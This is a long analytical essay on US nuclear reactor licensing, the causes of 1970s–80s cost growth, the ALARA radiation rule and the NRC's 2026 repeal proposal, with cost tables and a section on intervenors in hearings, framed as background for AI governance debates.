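# Nuclear regulation, reactor costs and the lessons drawn for AI governance

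## Reactor licensing in the United States and the dispute over nuclear costs

A company that wants to build and run a nuclear power plant in the United States needs approval from a federal regulator, which was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) until January 1975 and has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) since then. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, utilities and government bodies ordered 259 reactors between 1953 and 2003, the last in 1978, and cancelled 124. Reactors that came into service in the 1980s cost several times as much, after inflation, as those of the early 1970s, and many took about twice as long to build.

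People have argued about the reason ever since. Some say that safety rules and lawsuits made reactors too expensive to compete, and some of them warn that regulation could do the same to artificial intelligence (AI). They often criticise the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. The policy scholar Roger Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, describes the rise in costs as a policy choice and considers its best-documented cause to be applying new safety requirements to half-built plants. The Heritage Foundation's *Competitive Nuclear Energy Investment* mainly blames activists for turning public opinion and then the government against nuclear power until investors put their money elsewhere, though it also gives some weight to interest rates and recession.

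Other writers attribute the high costs to problems during construction. In *Nuclear Plant Costs*, an article for the American Nuclear Society, Will Davis (2016) quotes Glenn Williams, who worked for two of the engineering firms that designed American plants. Williams names schedule delays and rework as the two biggest drivers of cost. When work had to be redone, the owner paid for the original job, for tearing it out, and for doing it again out of sequence and in awkward conditions. Davis also cites a study from the early 1970s by Theodore Barry, in which only about 12 percent of change notices stemmed from regulatory requirements. This is limited evidence about the cost of regulation, because the figure is a share of notices rather than dollars and the study predates the later 1970s, when the rules multiplied.

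A more pessimistic view, which Pielke reports from Grubler (2010) but does not share, is that the technology itself drove costs up because each generation of reactors was larger and more complex than the one before. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, did not single out one factor. Its report *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984) lists uncertain demand, very high capital costs, operating problems, growing regulatory requirements and public opposition. It adds that several utilities had recently met their budgets and schedules under the same procedures as the others. The rules therefore did not make an affordable plant impossible, though how much less those plants would have cost under lighter rules remains an open question.

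### How a utility obtained its licences

Congress set up a two-step licensing procedure in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and nearly all the reactors now running in the United States went through it. A utility needed a construction permit before it could build and an operating licence before it could load fuel. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the procedure's later form, which included an environmental review that the AEC did not carry out in the early years.

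The utility begins by filing a safety analysis report, which covers the proposed design, the site and the plant's expected response to hypothetical accidents. According to NRC guidance for applicants, both the report and the design are preliminary at this stage. The utility also submits an environmental report and financial information. NRC staff check that the application is complete, then examine in detail the surrounding population, the geology, the reactor, the discharges and the emergency plans. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, conducts its own review. Meanwhile, the staff draft an environmental impact statement, invite comments from other agencies and the public, and issue a final version.

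A public hearing follows, which the law requires at the construction permit stage even if nobody objects. A lawyer chairs the three-person panel, and the other two members have technical qualifications. Any member of the public may submit a statement or petition to join as a full party. Those who join are called intervenors, and they usually oppose the plant. If the application gets through these steps, the utility receives its permit.

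In the second step, when construction is well advanced, the utility files a final safety analysis report with the finished design and the operating and emergency procedures. The staff and the advisory committee review the plant again, but this time there is a hearing only if someone whose interests the licence might affect asks for one. In practice the regulator often licensed low-power testing first and full-power operation later.

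Dave Lochbaum (2014), in *Nuclear Licensing*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out that each step was a legal process in which opponents of the plant could object. An objection at the permit stage delayed a plant that existed only as drawings, while one at the licence stage could delay a nearly complete plant on which the utility had spent most of its money and was still paying interest.

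### Building before the design was settled

The AEC let utilities start building a plant before they submitted final technical data. It granted a permit if the application gave "reasonable assurance" that the plant could operate at the site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". The NRC's historians Walker and Wellock (2010) give three reasons in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*: reactor technology was too young for universal standards, the AEC wanted industry to try different designs, and a provisional permit gave the agency time to investigate open safety questions during construction. Officials knew that this approach was debatable, but they saw no other way for the country to have nuclear power quickly. Starting early exposed builders to the risk of late changes.

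That risk grew in the 1960s because utilities began to order plants much bigger than anything in service. By the end of the decade vendors were selling units of 800 to 1,000 megawatts, while operating experience was limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less. Between 1963 and 1969 the AEC issued 38 permits for reactors larger than the 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, which had not yet started up. From 1965 to 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its caseload grew by about 600 percent, and the average permit review lengthened from about a year to more than eighteen months.

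Emergency cooling was one question that stayed open too long. If a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In October 1967 a task force advised the AEC that, if this system failed, a melting core could breach the containment building, the heavy shell that engineers had counted on as the last barrier. Safety in such an accident therefore depended on the emergency system. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, and about 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core.

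Walker and Wellock stress that the model differed markedly from a real reactor. But the timing was bad, because more than fifty reactors had construction permits but not yet full-power licences. According to the Energy Information Administration, the AEC and its partners in government had issued 80 construction permits and 26 full-power licences by the end of 1970. The AEC published interim requirements in June 1971, held 135 days of hearings on them from early 1972, and adopted a final rule with small but important revisions.

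Regulators call a new requirement of this sort a backfit when it applies to an already approved plant, whether under construction or in operation. In a March 1968 report, which Davis summarises, the AEC estimated that nuclear plant costs had risen by 15 to 20 percent in a single year. Labour and materials accounted for about 6 percentage points. The rest came from higher borrowing costs, longer schedules, structures added as interpretations of safety requirements changed, and bigger allowances for changes to systems "significantly advanced in construction". These increases came before the environmental laws and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so neither can have started the problem.

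Not every late change came from federal regulators. The Office of Technology Assessment suspected that fast growth had left the industry with incomplete designs and inexperienced supervisors. Williams argues that nobody can plan construction properly until the engineering is complete, and that a small engineering change can disrupt all the work that follows.

### From the AEC to the NRC

President Eisenhower signed the Atomic Energy Act on 30 August 1954 (Holl, Anders and Buck, *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, 1986). The Act ended a government monopoly on the technology and left the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) with three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from it. The fear of over-regulation dates from the industry's beginning. In 1955 Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, said he worried that nuclear power would be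 "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

Orders were slow until General Electric offered in 1963 to build Oyster Creek for a fixed $66 million. The company expected to lose money on this "turnkey" contract and did. General Electric and its rival Westinghouse lost hundreds of millions of dollars on such contracts before they stopped offering them. Contract prices from those years therefore understate what reactors cost, and measuring later cost growth from them overstates that growth. The contracts were very effective at attracting orders. In 1967 nuclear plants made up almost half of the generating capacity that American utilities ordered.

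Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in December 1969, and President Nixon signed it on 1 January 1970. The act required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC interpreted this requirement narrowly, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled against it in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The agency chose not to appeal. In October 1971, its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that the AEC would no longer fight its political and commercial battles.

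On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which split up the AEC. The NRC took over its regulatory work the following January. Critics had long compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse, and defenders of strict oversight still appeal to that history. Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI* describes the split as a cure for a conflict of interest that recent transfers of licensing authority to the Department of Energy could bring back. Walker and Wellock add that Nixon had also asked for a separate agency during the energy crisis because he hoped it would license plants faster.

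The Energy Information Administration's yearly figures, added up by period, show how abruptly the boom ended.

| Years | Orders | Cancellations | Construction permits | Full-power licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–65 | 29 | 0 | 21 | 14 |
| 1966–68 | 65 | 0 | 42 | 5 |
| 1969–71 | 44 | 0 | 21 | 9 |
| 1972–74 | 108 | 16 | 45 | 36 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 | 46 | 17 |
| 1979–2003 | 0 | 71 | 2 | 51 |
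| Total | 259 | 124 | 177 | 132 |

Reactor orders peaked after the Calvert Cliffs ruling and the alarm over emergency cooling, which suggests that these events alone did not deter utilities, although those that ordered in 1973 may not yet have seen the effect on their costs. Orders then fell from 28 in 1974 to four in 1975. Utilities had also cancelled 53 units before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident cannot have started the decline, though it may have affected plants still under construction.

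Growth in electricity use slowed from 7.1 percent a year between 1960 and 1972 to 2.6 percent a year between 1973 and 1982. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities had postponed 70 reactors already on order by the end of September 1974 because their markets were shrinking or they were running out of money. *Nuclear plant cancellations*, a federally commissioned review, attributes the cancellations up to 1982 to problems with demand, finance and regulation.

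### Measuring cost and time

Correct cost figures for the same reactor can differ widely. The overnight cost is what the plant would cost if its builders could finish it at once, with no interest to pay. Real projects take years, during which wages and prices rise and the utility pays interest on money it has already spent. Utilities often add this interest during construction to the total, which is then in "mixed" dollars because it combines payments from years when a dollar bought different amounts. To compare plants fairly, an analyst has to convert the payments into constant dollars, which remove the effect of general inflation.

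The Office of Technology Assessment's chapter on costs, *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, works through an example. Suppose that general inflation is 7 percent a year, that nuclear labour and materials rise by 9 percent, and that the utility borrows at 12 percent. For a plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion, the chapter's percentages give these totals:

| Time to build | Total in current dollars | Total in constant dollars |
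|---|---|---|
| 8 years | $2.23 billion | $1.30 billion |
| 12 years | $3.33 billion | $1.48 billion |

A four-year delay adds $1.1 billion to the headline cost of the same plant, but only $180 million, or about 14 percent, in constant dollars. On these assumptions, delay alone would not come close to multiplying a reactor's real cost several times over. The calculation excludes the continuing cost of supervisors, overheads and idle crews during the delay, and it assumes that the design stays the same.

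Lead time is the period from the start of construction to commercial operation, but sources use different starting points. The Office of Technology Assessment counts from the date of the construction permit. Counting from the utility's decision to build, or from its permit application, gives a longer figure that includes the regulator's first review.

### Causes that changed together

In 1979 the Congressional Budget Office tried to determine how much of the delay came from public-sector actions, since legislation could address only those. This was difficult because so much else changed in the same years. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a count by the analyst Charles Komanoff that Pielke cites. Over the same decade, according to the General Accounting Office, the oil embargo and a recession sharply raised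 inflation and interest rates and lowered forecasts of demand. The share of utilities with a bond rating of AA or better fell from almost 80 percent at the start of the 1970s to less than a quarter by the early 1980s. The plants themselves also changed. A typical 1971 design needed about 2,000 feet of cable per megawatt, while plants under construction in the early 1980s averaged about 5,000.

Reactor costs rose along with the number of rules, but also with interest rates and the length of cable, so the correlation alone does not show that the rules caused the increase. The constant-dollar cost of coal plants rose about threefold while that of nuclear plants rose more than fivefold, so some of the pressure affected power stations of every kind. The comparison is only a partial check, because coal plants faced new pollution controls in the same period.

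Each kind of record covers a different part of the dispute over nuclear costs. A rulemaking file shows what the regulator required and what safety improvements it expected, but seldom the final cost. Hearing records date the intervenors' objections, so an investigator can compare them with the progress of construction. The history of a single plant may show who ordered rework and why, but not whether other plants had the same problem. Finding that out requires statistics on many plants, and isolating the effect of national rules requires evidence from other countries or from later reforms.

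A 1983 study for the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, separated reactors that their owners had deliberately postponed from the rest. Plants with permits from 1966 to 1971 had lead times of 60 to 80 months, while those with permits from 1971 to 1974 averaged 120 months. In the later group, plants without significant deliberate delays took only about ten months less than those with them. Open postponement because of weak demand or tight money therefore accounts for a small part of the increase.

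## The rulemaking record: what ALARA required and what it cost

Critics who blame safety rules for the cost of reactors name ALARA most often. It is one of the easier rules to examine, because the AEC and the NRC published its wording, their reasons for it and, for one part, a price in dollars.

### Why the legal limits were not enough

US rules allow a nuclear worker to receive up to 5 rem of radiation a year, and a member of the public up to 100 millirem (0.1 rem) from a licensed facility. Natural sources such as cosmic rays and radon give people another 300 to 400 millirem a year, according to E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026).

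Some radiation injuries, such as skin burns, occur only above a certain dose, and a limit set safely below that dose prevents them. Radiation also raises the chance of cancer, but the evidence for this comes mainly from people who received high doses, above all the survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. The linear no-threshold model (LNT) extends their risk in a straight line down to zero, so that half the dose carries half the risk. On this model, a legal limit marks the most risk that the regulator will accept, and people below it still face some, which is the reason for a duty to go below the limits. For example, a cheap shield that cut a worker's dose from 4 rem to 2 would halve the added risk of cancer, even though 4 rem was legal.

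LNT also allows regulators to add up small doses across a population. One rem to each of 1,000 people and a thousandth of a rem to each of a million people both come to 1,000 person-rem, so LNT implies the same number of deaths from each. The NRC assumes a little under six deaths for every 10,000 person-rem.

Nobody can check that figure directly at low doses. In the preamble to its 2026 proposal to repeal ALARA, the NRC quotes the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), the independent body whose recommendations most countries follow. The ICRP finds that cancer deaths among the bomb survivors rise in proportion to dose down to about 10 rem, and that below this level chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect. Among 10,000 Americans, about 2,000 can be expected to die of solid cancers without any added exposure. If each of them received 1 rem, LNT predicts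 about six extra deaths, while chance alone could easily move the total by 40 in either direction.

Opponents of LNT think it exaggerates the danger, because cells repair damage and have more time to do so when a dose arrives slowly. Steven Biegalski, who heads the nuclear engineering programme at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told E&E News that there is "really no evidence" of harm at the present limits. In 2015 three petitions went further, asking the NRC to abandon LNT and ALARA and to let the public receive the same doses as workers, on the theory that low doses are good for people. The agency refused in 2021, noting that no authoritative scientific body supported using that theory to set rules.

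The case for LNT rests partly on the lack of a better-supported alternative. NRC staff argued in 2012 that a threshold was unlikely, because the cell's defences are efficient but can fail. The NRC also cites a 2020 review of low-dose studies, which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. That conclusion leaves open whether a few hundred millirem does any harm, but it doesn't support the idea that 5 rem a year is harmless.

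### From "practicable" to "reasonably achievable"

The ICRP recommended in 1959 that doses be kept "as low as practicable". The AEC added the phrase to its regulations in December 1970, as public concern about radiation grew. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at the AEC's own Livermore laboratory, had warned that exposing the whole population to the average dose then permitted, 170 millirem a year, would cause many thousands of extra cancers annually. With the NRC's present risk figure, the same calculation for 200 million people gives about 20,000 deaths a year. The AEC replied that real plants exposed the public to only a tiny fraction of that dose. The new wording partly addressed the resulting question of why the rules allowed so much more than the plants needed.

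The 1970 rule did not define "practicable" in numbers. The AEC proposed numbers in June 1971 and held long hearings on them. The NRC issued them in May 1975 as Appendix I to Part 50, the part of the federal code on reactor licences. Appendix I covers the small quantities of radioactive gas and liquid that a reactor releases in normal operation, and it has two steps.

The first is a set of design objectives for the most exposed person outside the plant:

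| Release from each reactor | Design objective per year |
|---|---|
| Liquids | 3 millirem to the whole body, 10 to any organ |
| Noble gases | 5 millirem to the whole body, 15 to the skin |
| Iodine and particles released to the air | 15 millirem to any organ |

The general limit for the public was then 500 millirem, so these objectives were around a hundredth of it. The objectives did not depend on cost, and a designer whose plant would exceed them had to improve the treatment of its releases.

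The second step is a cost test. The designer lists further equipment of proven types, ranks it by how much dose each dollar would avert, and adds items in that order as long as the benefit to people living within 50 miles exceeds the cost. As an interim measure, the NRC valued each person-rem averted at $1,000. It also offered many utilities an exemption from the cost test. A utility qualified if it had applied for its construction permit between January 1971 and early June 1976 and its equipment met guides that the regulatory staff had proposed in February 1974.

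Later in 1975 the NRC replaced "practicable" with "reasonably achievable", following a similar change by the ICRP. Under the NRC's definition, licensees were to consider the state of technology and the cost of improvements relative to their health and safety benefits. The definition also included other social and economic considerations and the use of atomic energy in the public interest, which are phrases vague enough to support almost any reading.

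The rules for worker doses developed differently. Part 20 of the code, which contains the general radiation standards, at first said only that licensees "should" make every reasonable effort to keep doses low. In guidance first issued in the 1970s, NRC staff told designers to consider shielding, room layout and access for maintenance, but did not set a cost above which designers could stop reducing doses.

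The NRC revised Part 20 in 1991, making ALARA an enforceable duty for every licensee and cutting the general public limit to 100 millirem. The revision adopted much of what the ICRP had recommended in 1977. By then the ICRP was about to recommend a stricter limit for workers, an average of 2 rem a year over five years, but the NRC kept its limit of 5 rem. American practice thus combined a comparatively high limit with a legal duty to keep doses well below it where reasonable.

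### A worked example of the cost test

The NRC has since raised the value it places on a person-rem in its own cost-benefit analyses, to $2,000 in 1995 and $5,200 in 2022. The 2022 figure is about $9 million, the value assigned to preventing one death, multiplied by the risk of death per person-rem. Appendix I still contains the original $1,000.

Suppose that a filter would avert 20 person-rem a year. Spread over two million people living near the plant, that is a hundredth of a millirem each, or about one part in 35,000 of what they receive from nature. Whether the owner has to install it depends on its yearly cost:

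| Yearly cost of the filter | Cost per person-rem averted | At $1,000 | At $5,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $20,000 | Fails | Fails |
| $60,000 | $3,000 | Fails | Passes |

If LNT is exactly right, the expensive filter would cost roughly $34 million for each death it prevented, and the cheaper one about $5 million. Even then, the expensive filter fails the test.

Most of the rise from $1,000 to $5,200 reflects inflation rather than a tighter standard. The NRC set the newer value in 2014 dollars, and $1,000 in 1975 had the buying power of about $4,400 in 2014. In real terms, the value rose by only about a fifth. An owner who compares costs at today's prices with the unadjusted $1,000 in Appendix I faces a more lenient test than an owner did in 1975.

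The test also limits how much a plant's owner can be required to spend. If a plant's untreated releases would give its neighbours a combined 100 person-rem a year, then at $1,000 per person-rem the owner would never have to spend more than $100,000 a year to reduce them. Neither the design objectives nor the duty to reduce worker doses has such a cap, so any large expense that ALARA imposed on builders probably came from one of those.

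### Did "reasonable" come to mean "affordable"?

Jack Devanney, an engineer who has worked on a molten-salt reactor design, puts ALARA at the centre of his book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020). If every dose does some harm, he reasons, no amount of protection is ever enough on safety grounds, so only cost can stop a regulator from asking for more, and the regulator has to judge which costs are reasonable. According to Devanney, regulators came to treat a cost as reasonable if the owner could bear it and still sell electricity at about the same price as other power stations. On this account, cheaper ways of building reactors would only make room for further requirements, so nuclear power could never undercut its rivals, however good the technology became.

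The wording of the rules does not support Devanney. The NRC's definition compares the cost of an improvement with its benefit to health, whereas his standard compares the cost of the whole plant with the price of coal or gas power. If "reasonable" meant "affordable", the owner of an unusually cheap plant would have to buy the $400,000 filter just because the owner could afford it. Under Appendix I, the filter fails the test whether the plant is cheap or expensive, because the value of a person-rem does not depend on the owner's profits.

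The dates also fit his argument poorly. Nuclear costs were already climbing fast in the late 1960s, before "as low as practicable" entered the regulations, and reactor orders peaked after it did. Utilities were postponing many reactors by 1974, the year before the NRC issued Appendix I. ALARA became an enforceable duty under Part 20 thirteen years after the last order.

Even if a rule did not affect decisions to order plants, it could have raised the cost of those already under construction. Most of the costly reactors of the 1980s got their permits in the 1970s, and their designers had to plan for low releases and low worker doses. But many of these designers could use the 1974 guides and skip the cost test. The rest of the ALARA expense would have been mostly for shielding, filters, waste treatment and changes to floor plans.

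Much of what made those plants more elaborate was protection against accidents. The AEC and the NRC required emergency cooling systems, duplicate pumps, earthquake supports and fire barriers under separate rules with their own standards of proof. ALARA, which concerns routine doses, also does not explain why later plants needed so much more cable. Blaming ALARA for the whole rise in costs means counting these other requirements as part of it.

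The two kinds of rule overlap in places. Designers must show that radiation doses after a hypothetical accident would stay below a certain level. The basic level is 25 rem, but NRC guidance sets it at a quarter or a tenth of that for some accidents. The NRC's 2026 proposal would replace these fractions with a single criterion of 10 rem. LNT also makes an accident look worse, because it counts predicted deaths among large numbers of people who each receive a very small dose. Devanney can fairly argue that the same fear of small doses influenced both sets of rules. But that claim about regulators' attitudes needs evidence of how they chose the accident rules, which the text of ALARA doesn't provide.

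Devanney gives a more concrete example from Britain, where regulators reviewing a Japanese reactor design pressed the vendor to add filtration to the ventilation system, although the doses to the public were already minute. Larger filters need ducts and space, so ALARA, though a rule about routine doses, can affect what a builder has to build as well as daily operation.

The example explains American costs less well. British law requires a company to reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, which favours spending more than the American test does, where a dollar of cost offsets a dollar of benefit. The review also took place in the 2010s, some forty years after American costs began to climb. It does not show that the regulators demanded more because the reactor was cheap, which is the distinctive part of Devanney's argument. Some countries that follow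 the same international principle have built reactors for much less.

### Stricter in practice than on paper

When defenders of ALARA cite the rule's text, critics can fairly reply that inspectors and plant managers applied it more strictly than its drafters intended. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the industry's main complaint is that "reasonable" is subjective and has exposed licensees to demands that safety did not justify.

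The NRC now largely agrees. In its proposal, it describes how people gradually came to expect every available means of reducing a dose to be used, however small the reduction. It attributes this to the lack of a clear stopping point and the threat of enforcement. Managers have reason to overspend on shielding, because if they spend too little they may have to defend the decision to an inspector. Ordinary descriptions of the rule also tend to omit the word "reasonably". For example, the summary of *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), an NPR report, describes a standard meant to keep exposure "as low as possible".

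According to the NRC, the amount licensees are willing to spend to avert a given dose varies widely and is generally far higher than the agency's own value of $5,200 per person-rem. Many would presumably buy a filter that costs more than that per person-rem averted, even though the NRC would not consider it cost-justified.

This finding gives the critics only limited support. Owners have their own reasons to reduce doses. A worker who reaches the annual limit cannot do more radiation work that year, and the industry's institute compares plants on their total worker dose. Some of the spending above the NRC's value would therefore have happened without ALARA. The preamble also gives no total for the excess and does not separate operating plants from plants under construction.

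The NRC's change of position also calls for some caution. When it rejected the petitions in 2021, it had heard the same complaints about excessive cost and stifled innovation. It answered that licensees complied by taking reasonable measures to track and reduce doses, and did not have to reach an absolute minimum or use every possible method. The agency now says that this description "remains true today" but that practice has departed from it. Between the two statements, the president ordered the agency to reconsider the rule. The new account of practice may still be right, and it fits what the industry has long said, but the agency reached it under instructions that pointed towards that conclusion.

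Even if the account is right, it supports only half of Devanney's argument. It suggests that demands tended to grow because nobody could say when to stop, but not that they grew until nuclear power cost as much as coal. The second claim would need evidence that more profitable plants faced higher demands for the same reduction in dose.

### The attempt at repeal

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, part of a wider effort to speed up reactor licensing. It told the NRC to reconsider its reliance on LNT and ALARA and to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which a licensee would have no further duty. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order says that LNT and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis" and force plants to protect people against radiation below levels that occur naturally.

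The comparison with nature is accurate, since the design objectives in Appendix I are one or two percent of the natural whole-body dose. But it does not show whether a plant's releases are harmless, because under LNT they add to the risk that people already face from natural radiation.

The Energy Department, which sets its own radiation rules for its laboratories and weapons sites, acted first, moving to drop ALARA in January 2026. It had issued guidance on the principle to its contractors in 1980 and made it a regulation in 1993, according to Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos*. McDermott (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, that the department had stopped using ALARA by July.

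The NRC announced its own proposal on 1 July 2026 and published it formally two weeks later. It did not follow the order's direction on the science. It found no consensus on a dose below which cancer does not occur, concluded that the evidence did not support a simple pass-or-fail limit, and kept the linear model as the best available basis for its standards. It described its existing standards as sound and blamed the way people had applied them.

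The proposal would still delete ALARA from the regulations and replace it with a "graded approach to dose management". Licensees would have to take stronger precautions as doses passed set levels below the legal limit. At lower levels these would be familiar measures such as training, monitoring and warning signs. Closer to the limit they would include more shielding or more detailed planning of the work. NRC guidance would suggest suitable levels and the measures for each. The aim would be to make sure that nobody exceeds the limit, whereas under ALARA licensees reduce doses because every reduction is worth something.

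The agency considered keeping ALARA and simply explaining that "reasonably" means what it says. It decided that a clarification would not last.

The proposal would keep the standard dose limits for workers and the public, as the NRC (2026) stressed in its press release and its chairman, Ho Nieh, has often repeated, but it would also make those limits easier to exceed. Workers could go over some annual limits if their total dose over several years stayed below a cap. Licensees could ask for higher limits for members of the public, both on land they control and elsewhere, if they provided adequate controls. (The current rules already allow requests for up to 500 millirem a year for the public.) The agency also proposed raising the dose levels that apply to routine releases, as Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) points out.

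### What the estimated saving shows

The NRC estimates in its draft analysis that the whole package would save licensees about $9.53 million a year. States that license radioactive materials under agreements with the NRC would save about $244,000, and the NRC would save about $704,000.

These are small sums for the nuclear industry. The $9.53 million covers every kind of licensee, including hospitals, universities and companies that use radioactive sources to inspect welds. Even if all of it went to the country's roughly 95 power reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year. Forty years of those savings, at the 7 percent discount rate the NRC uses, would be worth about $1.3 million today, compared with the billions that a large reactor costs.

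The $1.3 million estimate measures what licensees would save from now on if the rule changed, not what ALARA has added to the cost of a reactor. Operating plants have already paid for their shielding and filters and cannot recover that money. The NRC also expects existing radiation programmes to comply with the new rule and would not require anyone to change them, so the estimate was almost bound to be low. The analysis also lists effects that the agency could not quantify. A company designing a new reactor might save much more by leaving out concrete that an older plant already contains, and builders in the 1970s might have done the same.

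The NRC has not documented a large continuing burden from ALARA. In its preamble, the agency refers to "significant economic costs" and stifled innovation. It wanted to justify repeal, so it had every reason to count the savings it could find, and they came to about $10 million a year in total. The claim that ALARA multiplied construction costs needs other evidence, such as cost estimates for the same plant designed with and without the ALARA features.

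Nieh's statements fit this reading. According to McDermott, he told reporters that he did not expect major changes at existing large reactors. He sees the benefit in new designs, whose developers have to guess how much shielding will satisfy an inspector. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* quotes him as saying that they are trying to "hit a moving target". A vague rule could plausibly raise construction costs this way, because a designer who cannot know how much shielding is enough will tend to build more than necessary or will have to redesign later. Neither the NRC nor Nieh has estimated how much this adds to construction costs.

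### Objections to repeal and the case for a clearer rule

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long campaigned for stricter nuclear safety, objects that doses could gradually rise once licensees no longer have a duty to reduce them. It sees the limits as a legal maximum that should not become the normal level of exposure.

The NRC's own model partly supports this objection. By the agency's risk figure, a year at the worker limit of 5 rem carries about a 1 in 350 chance of eventually dying from cancer as a result, and a year at the public limit carries about a 1 in 17,000 chance. Few people come near either limit now, and average worker doses have fallen greatly since the 1970s. But the worker limit is two and a half times the average annual limit that the ICRP recommends, and ALARA was part of why this gap mattered little in practice.

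The NRC answers that its limits lie well below the doses associated with known health effects, and that licensees may keep their present programmes. Even if both points are true, doses could still rise at some sites, because licensees could also cut their programmes. How far doses would rise depends on owners' other reasons for keeping them low. Those reasons are probably strong at large power plants but may be weaker at small companies that handle radioactive materials, where nobody publishes a ranking of worker doses.

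Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, object to the reason for the change as well as its effects. They regard LNT and ALARA as established foundations of nuclear safety and see the attack on both as part of a loosening of standards to supply electricity for AI data centres. The NRC's preamble gives this view some support, since it lists international competition in energy-hungry technologies such as AI among the reasons for urgent action. A bad motive would affect how far to trust the agency's judgement about a standard as open to interpretation as "reasonable", though it would not make the rule itself wrong.

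The proposal also has a logical difficulty, because the NRC keeps the model from which it derived the duty to reduce doses but would drop the duty. It defends this by saying that at very low doses the margin of error includes zero harm, so further reductions are not worth requiring. International standards still call for doses to be as low as reasonably achievable, and the NRC says that a licensee who follows its rules will count as meeting them. In effect, the agency would decide once for everyone what is reasonable, whereas licensees and inspectors now decide case by case. That is defensible if the levels in the new guidance are well chosen. The cost test in Appendix I did something similar in 1975 by putting a price on each person-rem, but it kept the incentive to make cheap reductions at any dose. The graded approach would remove that incentive below its lowest level.

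The case for modernising the rules does not depend on Devanney's theory or on rejecting LNT. In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, Nieh argues that engineers, operators and workers can do their jobs better when they know what the regulator expects. Most of Part 20 still calculates doses by methods that the ICRP recommended in 1977, and the rules on reactor releases use methods from 1959. Licensees need special approval to use newer, more accurate methods, many of which the proposal would approve in advance. It would also let people who care for patients undergoing radiation treatment choose to accept a higher dose.

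None of these improvements requires the repeal of ALARA, and the NRC began work on better dose calculations long before the executive order. In 2014 it asked for comments on a plan to bring its rules closer to the ICRP's newer recommendations. Most commenters opposed the plan, largely because they doubted the safety benefits would justify the cost of switching. Licensees who found the existing rules burdensome still had reasons to prefer them to new ones. The NRC dropped the plan in December 2016, saying the existing rules protected people adequately.

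By early December 2026 the NRC had not issued a final rule, so ALARA remained in force for its licensees. The executive order had set a deadline of 23 November 2026, and in March agency officials still said they would meet it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). Public comments closed on 31 August. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), compiled from the agency's schedule, gave 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

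## Court and hearing records: how far intervenors delayed reactors

An objection at a hearing or in court delays a reactor only if nothing else is already holding it up, and in the 1970s reactors were often held up for other reasons. But people who blame regulation for the cost of reactors usually also blame the plants' opponents for dragging out hearings and going to court.

### How an intervention worked

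Opponents of a licence first had to show standing, a personal stake in the outcome. The Atomic Energy Act grants a hearing to any person "whose interest may be affected". From 1976 the NRC applied much the same test as the federal courts, so opponents had to show that the plant threatened them with a concrete harm of a kind that nuclear or environmental law covers. Licensing boards generally presumed such a harm for people who lived within about 50 miles of the plant. A group could qualify through a member who lived that close.

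The would-be intervenor also had to file specific objections, called contentions, such as a claim that the utility had underestimated an earthquake fault near the site. The board admitted a contention if it was relevant to the licence and had a reasonably specific basis, without yet deciding whether it was right. One admitted contention was enough to make someone a party.

Discovery came next, as in a civil lawsuit. The parties demanded documents from one another and sent written questions that the other side had to answer. *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (Rehnquist, 1978), a Supreme Court opinion, describes the licensing of two reactors at Midland, Michigan. A coalition of local environmental groups and the United Automobile Workers sent more than 300 questions to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and tried to question its chairman under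 oath. The board allowed neither. The coalition later filed 119 environmental contentions but did not attend the hearings on them.

The board could dismiss a contention before the hearing if the parties had no real dispute about the facts. On the remaining contentions, witnesses for the utility, the regulator's staff and the intervenors testified, and each side cross-examined the others. A small group with a good lawyer could question government experts in public. The board then granted the licence, with or without conditions, or refused it. The losing side could go to an appeal board, then to the commissioners if they agreed to take the case, and finally to a federal court of appeals.

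A decision in the utility's favour normally took effect at once, so an appeal did not by itself stop the work. Courts were also reluctant to stop it. In April 1972 opponents of one plant asked for a halt to construction until the AEC had finished its environmental review, and the D.C. Circuit rejected the request as premature (*Coalition for Safe Nuclear Power v. Atomic Energy Comm'n*, 1972).

### Calvert Cliffs and the licensing halt

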